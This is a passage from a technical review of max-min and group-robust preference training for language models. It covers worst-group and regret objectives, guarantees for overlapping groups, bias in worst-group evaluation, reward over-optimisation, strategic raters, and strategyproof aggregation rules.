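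The method adapts group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed for classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their problem was that a classifier can be accurate on average by relying on a misleading cue. In one of their datasets, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and a model that learns to use the water as a cue will misclassify waterbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land, so these errors barely affect the average loss.

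Their algorithm is almost the same as the one above, but it changes the group weights gradually instead of switching to the worst group at every step. They found the gradual version more stable. However, their classifiers get group labels only during training, so at test time one set of predictions must be a compromise between all the groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization doesn't need that compromise when the prompt names the group.

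Minimising the largest group loss failed at first because large networks can memorise their training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost nothing to minimise. When networks were trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, training on the average loss and training on the worst-group loss both gave 41.1% accuracy for the worst group on new photographs. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents memorising, that accuracy rose to 86.7% under worst-group training and fell to 37.8% under average training.

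Sagawa and colleagues also compared worst-group training with a simpler method, drawing examples from every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the length of training for each method before comparing them. The table gives each method's accuracy for the worst group.

| Task | Average loss | Equal sampling | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
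| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieves most of the gain. On the language task, it makes the worst group slightly worse off, because the groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling corrects only for size. A developer whose groups of raters are unequal in size should therefore try balancing the data first, and expect worst-group training to add the most when some groups' preferences are harder to learn.

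DPO can fail in the same way, by memorising. If each pair of responses appears only once in the data, the model can always lower the loss by making the preferred response more probable, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty then has little effect, and every group's training loss can approach zero while the model does badly on new prompts from some groups.

### The largest loss is not the lowest utility

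*TPO* (2026), a later method for robust preference training, presents MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization as applications of the same worst-case idea. But the two methods can prioritize different groups, because MaxMin-RLHF targets the group with the lowest expected reward, while Group Robust Preference Optimization targets the group whose preference labels the model predicts worst.

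Suppose that each group compares the same two responses many times. Raters in the first group prefer response *y* 60% of the time, and raters in the second prefer it 95% of the time. If a group's raters choose *y* with probability *q* and the model predicts this perfectly, its average loss is

$$-q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.673 for the first group and 0.199 for the second. Training can't lower either loss any further, but the first group's is still more than three times as large, so that group's weight keeps growing. If the groups start with equal weights and the step size is η = 0.01, the first group has about 99% of the weight after 1,000 steps.

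The objective then gives the developer almost no information about the second group. That group's loss stays below 0.673 as long as the model predicts that its raters choose *y* at least 51.2% of the time. The model could therefore treat a 95% preference as a nearly even split without increasing the worst-group loss.

The extra weight may also go to the group with less at stake. If both groups choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same consistency, a 60% preference corresponds to a utility difference of 0.41 and a 95% preference to one of 2.94. The 60% group might value the two responses at 9.41 and 9, and the 95% group at 2.94 and 0. The 60% group has the higher loss even though it is far better off whichever response it gets. A 60/40 split can also come from two camps with strong, opposite preferences. More weight on the group won't help then either, because the model can't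 tell the two camps apart.

One remedy is to subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise the largest regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves for that group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \Big( L_g(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} L_g(\pi') \Big)$$

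They show the difference with a simple estimation problem. One source of data always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates of the mean are 0.3 and 0.6, scored by squared error.

| Estimate | Loss on first source | Loss on second source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

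The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise, and minimising the largest regret selects it. Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, because the second source is so noisy that its loss exceeds the first source's under both estimates. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns that a few noisy sites can dominate the result in the same way when researchers combine trials from several sites.

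Suppose the model can't distinguish the two groups of raters and has to predict one probability for both. Minimising the largest loss gives 60%, which is perfect for the first group and leaves the second 0.33 above its lowest possible loss. Minimising the largest regret gives 79.5%, which leaves each group 0.10 above its lowest possible loss. If the prompt names the group and the network can fully use that information, both regrets can be zero at once.

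According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), the regret version needs only a simple change to Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. A developer would first have to estimate each group's lowest loss, for instance by training a model on that group alone. The estimate will be poor for a group with few comparisons.

Minimizing the largest regret can also lead to a worse choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and a second model has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third model, with losses of 0 and 1, makes the first group's lowest possible loss 0. The largest regret is exactly 0.5 for the first model and just over 0.5 for the second, so the rule picks the first. The old objection to maximin therefore applies to regrets too, because compared with the second model, this choice lowers the first group's loss by a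 tiny amount and raises the second group's by 0.5.

### What the tests of the method found

Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on synthetic data with eight possible actions, 300 comparisons and two groups with opposite priorities. The groups differed in size (20% and 80% of the data), in which actions they compared, or in both. The baselines were ordinary training and training that weighted each comparison inversely to its group's size. Over 20 runs in the main set-up, worst-group training had the lowest worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group reward error, which is how much true reward a group loses when the model picks its action. When the groups differed only in size, weighting by size did nearly as well.

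Two of the additional tests show loss and reward moving in opposite directions. They use a variant of the method based on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared loss gives $h_\pi$ a fixed target, so the model can't keep lowering the loss by increasing $h_\pi$ without limit. When the groups had compared different actions, worst-group IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A developer who looked only at the loss would have chosen the model that served its worst-off group less well. The DPO version had the lowest reward error in the same tests.

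The test with a language model uses Google's Gemma-2B and survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics. For each question, the data give the percentage of people in a country who chose each answer. The five countries are Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions each. The prompt includes the country in both ordinary and worst-group IPO, so the comparison measures the effect of the worst-group objective separately from the benefit of knowing the country.

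Averaged over five runs, worst-group training gave a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. It put more weight on two countries whose answers the model predicted poorly before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most questions of the five countries, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the model's poor predictions for it.

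Several features of the test limit what a developer can conclude from it. Ramesh and colleagues label each country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. If 45% of a country choose one answer and 40% choose another, the training data record only that the first one wins. These labels avoid the problem of noisy groups by removing the disagreement within each country. Setting β = 0.01 also makes the target for $h_\pi$ equal to 50, which means raising the winner's odds against the loser by a factor of about $10^{21}$. The model therefore learns to give each country's leading answer with near certainty, although the stated aim was to match the whole distribution of answers.

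The test set is a tenth of the data, so China has only about 31 test questions. An accuracy of 70% on 31 questions has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The test also leaves out the baseline that weights by group size. It measures how well the model reports a country's opinion, not how well it serves the people who live there.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They leave the choice of χ for future work.

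### A guarantee for every overlapping group

People belong to many groups at once. A developer can train a policy for each group if the groups don't overlap, but a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups and can't receive three different policies. Training a policy for every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical, since 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with hardly any raters.

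Brodkey and colleagues solve this for a single prompt with a fixed list of *m* responses. Their algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups she belongs to. After she compares two responses, the algorithm shifts each of those lotteries towards the response she preferred. It also raises a group's weight if that group's lottery would have done better on the comparison than the mixture did. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

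The guarantee compares the policy with the best fixed lottery for each group, meaning the single lottery that would give the group's members the highest average utility if they all received it. Let $\varepsilon_k$ limit how far any fixed lottery can beat the policy in comparisons by members of group *k*, measured as the share of wins minus the share of losses. If the group makes up a share $p_k$ of the population and the algorithm sees *T* comparisons, each from a different user, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all groups at once,

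$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T p_k}} + \frac{8RH}{T p_k}$$

*R* is *m* − 1 if the algorithm chooses which responses to compare using its current policy, and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 if it picks pairs at random. *H* grows with the distance the policy may move from the reference policy and with the logarithm of the number of groups.

In the running example with no limit on that distance, δ = 0.05 and the better way of choosing pairs, 10,000 comparisons give $\varepsilon_k$ = 0.77 for group 2. This guarantees very little, because no lottery can win by more than 1. A million comparisons reduce it to 0.07. A group with 1% of the population would need 20 times as many comparisons as group 2 for the same guarantee. The number of groups matters much less than their size. Going from 2 groups to 1,000 raises the error for a group of a given size by about 60%.

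To turn this into utility, Brodkey and colleagues make the same assumptions as Gölz and colleagues, including a consistency κ that is the same for everyone. Let $W_k$ be the group's average utility under the policy and $W_k^*$ its average under its best fixed lottery. Then

$$W_k \ge \frac{W_k^*}{D} - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\kappa}$$

Here *D* is Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion for a whole population, which is about 5 in the running example. Brodkey and colleagues match it for every listed group. Even with unlimited data, their guarantee for each group is only 2 of its possible 10, less than the shared max-min lottery gives.

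The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members agree. Instead of dividing by *D*, a second theorem subtracts an amount proportional to the gap between what members would get from their individual favourites and what they would get from the group's best fixed lottery. Everyone in group 2 likes B best, so that gap is zero and the guarantee approaches the full 10. Groups that share a favourite response are therefore worth listing, even small ones, if they supply enough comparisons.

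Unlike maximin, this guarantee doesn't require the developer to decide which group is worse off, and a group that nothing can help doesn't worsen the outcome for the others. But it doesn't give priority to any group. If a group's best lottery is worth only 2 to it, the guarantee is relative to 2. Group Robust Preference Optimization offers something different. It limits the largest loss, but Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best.

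When the listed groups overlap, they can still hide people who are served badly. Suppose the population has three equal parts, and the developer lists one group made up of the first and second parts and another made up of the second and third. A policy that serves only the second part well gives each listed group an average of half the best it could get, although two-thirds of the population get nothing. Listing the whole population as a further group would reveal the problem, since its average is only a third of its best.

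In the coffee study, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work from home. The table gives the distortion for whichever group did worst in each run, averaged over runs. A distortion of 1 means a group does as well as it would under its best fixed lottery.

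| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm with everyone as the only group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group gets about 78% of the utility of its best lottery, and 1.08 means about 93%. The 95% interval for the difference between these two methods runs from 0.15 to 0.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But choosing a coffee at random, with no training, does nearly as well as the group-conditioned policy and better than both methods that give everybody the same lottery. One reason is that the study limits how far any lottery, including each group's best one, can be from equal chances, so no coffee can have a probability above about 73%.

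The choice of groups also favours the method. Brodkey and colleagues had already explored the coffee data and deliberately included three groups whose preferences ran against the population's. In the main test, simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, breaking ties at random. *D* is infinite for such raters, so there is no theoretical guarantee, but the result shows that the method can do much better than its worst-case bound. With noisier choices at κ = 4, the figures were similar, at 1.09 for the group-conditioned policy and 1.27 for Nash learning.

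In a second study, an AI model rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" under sixteen personas. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the group-conditioned policy and 1.36 for Nash learning. Random choice did much worse here, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

Both studies use a small, fixed set of options. The algorithm stores a separate probability for every response and saves its policy after each round, which isn't possible for a language model that can write any text. Nobody has yet shown that the guarantee holds when a neural network has to learn the policy across many prompts.

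## Checking the trained model

A developer who calls her model max-min aligned may mean only that she used a max-min method. She may also mean that no other policy she could have trained would leave the worst-off group better off. A single figure for the lowest reward can't support this stronger claim, because it doesn't show what other policies could have achieved or how the reward was measured.

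### What to report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for claims about serving different groups. Researchers should state whose judgements they used, how they sampled those people, how they collected the judgements and the responses, and which metric tests the claim. They should also give the number of raters and the uncertainty for each group beside the overall score. A max-min claim needs five further items:

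1. Each group's result, since the lowest figure alone doesn't show who is worst off or how close the others are.
2. Each group's own attainable best, which the developer can estimate by training a model for that group alone. A group that gets 2 out of a possible 2 has nothing more to gain, while a group that gets 2 out of 10 does.
3. The population average and the best average she could have reached. The difference is the price of the policy.
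4. The final group weights, which show whose results limited the minimum.
5. The scale, meaning where each group's zero and unit come from, and whether she took the minimum over averages, over kinds of prompt or over single responses.

For the running example, with a uniform reference policy and no KL penalty, the group figures are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
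| Expected utility before training | 5.67 | 5.00 |
| Expected utility after training | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Best attainable for this group alone | 10 | 10 |
| Under the policy with the best average | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of a response worth nothing | 17% | 0% |
| Final weight | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The average per person is 5.83, which is 2.17 below the attainable 8. The minimum is taken over the groups' expected utilities, and the scale treats a 5 for one group as equal to a 5 for the other, which can't be established from comparisons alone. A careful developer would also report the figures for always giving C, so that readers can judge whether raising the minimum by the last 0.83 justified lowering the average by 0.77.

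The weights also let a reader check the main claim, because for any set of weights, the highest weighted score a response can get is an upper limit on the minimum group score a policy can reach. At the final weights this limit is 5.83, which equals the policy's minimum and so proves that the policy is optimal. If the developer had reported equal weights, the limit would have been C's score of 6, and a reader could still tell that her result was within 0.17 of the best possible. With a language model, she has to estimate the limit by training another model on the weighted reward. If that model doesn't reach the highest possible weighted reward, the estimated limit will be too low and her policy will look closer to optimal than it is.

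Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give the weights a similar meaning when maximising average utility with a floor, a minimum utility guaranteed to each person. The floor can be the max-min value. A person's final weight is her ordinary weight plus an extra amount that is positive only if her floor limits the solution. They applied this to 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, after estimating each person's preferences from her own choices. Maximising the average and pooled training each left some people worse off than choosing between the responses at random. Floors removed the worst losses, but the average fell as the floors rose, and a small number of people accounted for this fall. Publishing the weights would show which people or groups these are.

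### The lowest of several estimates

Suppose a developer tests her model on ten groups, and each group truly prefers its responses to the reference model's 55% of the time. With about 100 judgements per group, each estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too low:

$$55 - 1.54 \times 5 \approx 47$$

There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten estimates falls below 50%. The evaluator would then report that her worst-off group prefers the old model, although no group does.

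This bias is largest when the groups are equal. If one group were at 45% and the other nine at 60%, the lowest estimate would be only about 0.3 points too low on average, because the same group would nearly always come last. Max-min training tends to make the groups equal, so the bias lowers the score of a successful model more than that of a model that fails a single group. The bias also grows with the number of groups. With two groups at 55%, the lowest estimate would average about 52%, so a developer can make her model look fairer by testing fewer groups.

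Choosing between versions of a model creates an error in the other direction by raising the lowest estimate. Suppose she saves 20 versions during training, each with a true rate of 55% for every group, and keeps the one whose lowest estimate is highest. If the errors are independent, that estimate averages about 52%. In a fresh test of the same version, the lowest estimate would average 47%.

One remedy is to use half of the judgements to find the lowest group and the other half to estimate its result. In the example, the estimate from the second half averages 55%, though its standard error rises to 7 points. When the groups differ, the group that scores lowest in the first half may not be the true lowest, so this estimate tends to be higher than the true minimum. The developer should also choose the model version using one set of prompts and raters and report results from another.

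If she wants to say which groups do badly, she needs intervals that hold for all ten at once. She can give each group a 99.5% interval, which makes the chance that all ten contain their true values at least 95%. Each interval then extends 14 points on either side of the estimate instead of 10.

Claiming only that every group scores at least a certain level requires less evidence. She can subtract 1.645 standard errors from each group's estimate and report the lowest result. This is a valid 95% lower limit on the true minimum for any number of groups, because it can exceed that minimum only if the worst-off group's own limit is too high. But if all ten groups have a true score of 55%, she needs about 1,000 judgements per group to have an even chance of showing that they all exceed 50%. By comparison, the main test in MaxMin-RLHF used 50 prompts.

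For small groups, Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further if the group has few judgements. Pooling reduces the bias of the minimum, but it can hide a small group that the model really serves badly, so the developer should publish the unpooled estimates too.

### When the worst group's reward model is wrong

A larger test reduces noise in the evaluation but doesn't correct errors in the rewards used for training. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model as a stand-in for the true preferences and trained others on its labels. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its score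 from the trained reward models kept rising, while its score from the stand-in rose at first and then fell.

Max-min training is especially prone to this problem because it optimizes hardest against the worst-off group's reward model, which may have the least training data. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a small group's comparisons limit the model's error only in the few directions they cover. The model may be accurate on the kinds of response the group has judged but badly wrong on others, and training can move the policy towards those others.

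Suppose a fourth response, D, is truly worth 7 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, but group 2's reward model scores it at 9. A model trained with max-min then gives D five times in six and A otherwise. The developer sees an expected utility of 7.5 for each group, compared with the 5.83 that was possible without D, but group 2's true expected utility is 0.83. The error also reduces group 2's final weight from 0.58 to 0.25, because the group now appears easy to satisfy. A utilitarian developer with the same reward models would still choose A, since group 2's score counts for only a fifth of the average. Group 2 would then get nothing, but the developer's figures would be accurate.

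A developer can look for over-optimisation by testing several versions of the model at different distances from the reference policy. For each group, she compares the learned reward with the judgements of raters who took no part in training. If a group's learned reward rises while its members' approval falls, she should stop training earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or collect comparisons of the new responses. A second reward model fitted to the same few comparisons is a weak check, because it often shares the first one's errors.

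There is little direct evidence of how much this matters under max-min training. In Mukherjee and colleagues' film-review test, a small minority did much worse with learned rewards than with the true ones. But that comparison varied the reward model, not the amount of training, so it doesn't show whether further training made the minority worse off.

Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, preference collapse, in which stronger optimisation concentrates the policy on a few high-reward responses. This can undo a max-min solution that depends on a lottery. If the model in the running example stopped giving B and always gave C, group 2 would fall from 5.83 to 5. Sampling many responses to the same prompt would show the change.

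### Raters who shade their answers

Raters can also make a reward model wrong on purpose. Suppose group 2 knows how the developer will use its marks and slightly understates the value of C. The table shows what happens when either group, or both, understates C's value.

| Reported value of C for groups 1 and 2 | Policy | Group 1's true utility | Group 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 (the truth) | 83% C, 17% B | 5.83 | 5.83 |
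| 7 and 4 | 77% C, 23% B | 5.38 | 6.15 |
| 7 and 2 | 50% A, 50% B | 5 | 5 |
| 6 and 5 | 91% C, 9% B | 6.36 | 5.45 |
| 6.5 and 4.5 | 83% C, 17% B | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| 5.5 and 3.5 | 50% A, 50% B | 5 | 5 |

If group 2 reports 4, it looks worse off under C than it is, so the developer compensates it with more of B. If it reports 2, C no longer looks like a useful compromise, so the developer drops it and group 2 gets less than if it had told the truth. The developer keeps C as long as the two reported values add up to more than 10. Each group can therefore gain by moderately understating C's value if the other is truthful, but both lose if both understate it too much.

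A small lie would be very hard to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, group 2's raters choose A over C about 7 times in 1,000 if they answer truthfully. To make C look like a 4, they would have to choose A over C about 18 times in 1,000, and C over B two or three times in 1,000 instead of 7. With a few hundred comparisons, a developer couldn't distinguish these changes from chance.

Group 2's raters could gain even more by being careless on purpose, because on raw rewards their group gets 7.37 when they seem half as consistent as group 1's raters. Scaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes this incentive but not the incentive to understate C. Both kinds of lie need coordination in a large group, where one rater has little influence on the reward model, and are easier in a small one.

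A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In their example, two raters each value the first of two responses at 0.5. One rater values the second response at 0.75 and the other values it at 0.375, so maximin picks the first. If the rater who prefers the second response reports that the first is worth nothing to her, maximin picks the second. Her utility rises to 0.75, and the other rater's falls to 0.375. If the model can choose between the responses by lottery, misreporting still raises her utility to about 0.64.

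### What strategyproof methods cost

Random dictatorship is a simple strategyproof rule. It draws a rater, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the response she marks highest. Her marks matter only if the draw picks her, and then she does best by marking truthfully, so she has no incentive to lie. In the running example, drawing individuals with equal chances gives A 80% of the time, so group 1 gets 8 and group 2 gets 2. Drawing the groups with equal chances gives each group 5. This is 0.83 less than each gets under truthful maximin, because random dictatorship never gives C, which is nobody's favourite.

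Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can reproduce a random dictatorship's average results to any desired accuracy, so a developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater. They also prove that a random dictatorship's average utility can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This happens when a few people feel very strongly about something and most people mildly favour the opposite. In four collections of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible average. That result doesn't limit how much the worst-off person can lose.

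Kleine Buening and colleagues show more generally that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best average utility. In their worst case, each rater has a different favourite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Choosing a random rater's favourite gives each rater an expected utility of about 1/*k*, while the shared second choice would give each almost 1. The minimum here falls by the same factor as the average.

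The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which any strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes always follows the same voter. The theorem covers methods that give a single response. The extension to lotteries is less secure because it uses a theorem about rules that take only rankings as input, while these methods also estimate the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that no one has yet fully described the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility.

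Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It represents each rater's reward as a set of weights on a response's features, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons she supplies. This guarantee requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently. That is a strong assumption for text, where features are often linked. For example, more detailed responses are usually longer.

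The median is hard to manipulate because extreme reports don't move it, but for the same reason it protects minorities poorly. With four raters from group 1 and one from group 2, the median utilities for A, B and C are group 1's 10, 0 and 7, so a median rule picks A and group 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average utility as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. That requires the median to approach the average, which it doesn't when 20% of people feel strongly about something and the other 80% disagree with them. In the variant where A is worth −10 to group 2, A still has the highest median, although C has a higher average.

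Results on ordinary pooled training appear to conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues find it strategyproof if raters never contradict themselves and the mix of choices is the same in use as in training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that raters can gain by misreporting, because pooled training resembles the Borda rule. The first result concerns a model that chooses between two responses with a probability that reflects the raters' votes. Under the Borda rule, a rater's judgment of one pair affects how a response ranks against all the others, which gives raters more ways to manipulate the outcome. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that lying never helps in a model where two parties repeatedly select from an AI system's output, but that setting is too different from max-min training to offer a developer much reassurance.

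Developers could also pay raters to answer honestly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, discusses payments and peer prediction, which rewards a rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. With max-min training, peer prediction would have to compare each rater with others in her own group, or it might penalise minority raters for disagreeing with the majority.

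### Simulated and human raters

Most tests of max-min training use simulated raters, which avoids the problem of strategic rating. Simulations help check an algorithm because the researcher knows each group's true preferences, but they are weak evidence about people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a plausible synthetic persona is not the same as a sampled respondent, and that generating many personas doesn't show how common their views are.

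A simulator can also change which group looks worst off. Suppose two groups each prefer the trained model's responses 30% of the time. A simulator agrees with members of the first group 90% of the time and members of the second 70% of the time, with random errors. The simulated win rates are then 34% and 42%, so the group that the simulator predicts less accurately appears better off. Before relying on simulated results, a developer should measure the simulator's agreement with real members of every group and publish those figures.

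Human raters are also an imperfect standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot. They examined two collections of ratings. When they excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer can estimate how much of a group's apparent dissatisfaction is noise by asking raters some questions twice.

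Wojtowicz and colleagues' study uses real choices as evidence without training a model, but such choices show only what a rule would do if the estimated preferences were right. The strongest evidence would come from members of each group judging the finished model's responses without knowing which model wrote them. The language-model experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization all lack such a test. MaxMin-RLHF's rely on GPT-4, SharedRep-RLHF's on automatic scorers, and Group Robust Preference Optimization's on old survey answers.

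### Use in deployed models

The papers that introduced these three methods don't identify any deployed model trained with them. Their experiments use research models with at most 7 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness across groups, but they support this by citing two research papers, one by Ramesh and colleagues and one by Son and colleagues. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployed models are instead trained on the majority's choice for each pair.

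A company could use maximin without announcing it, so readers can't rule out a deployment from the research literature. Anyone who hears that a commercial model is max-min aligned should ask for the developer's own documentation of the training objective, along with the group results and weights.
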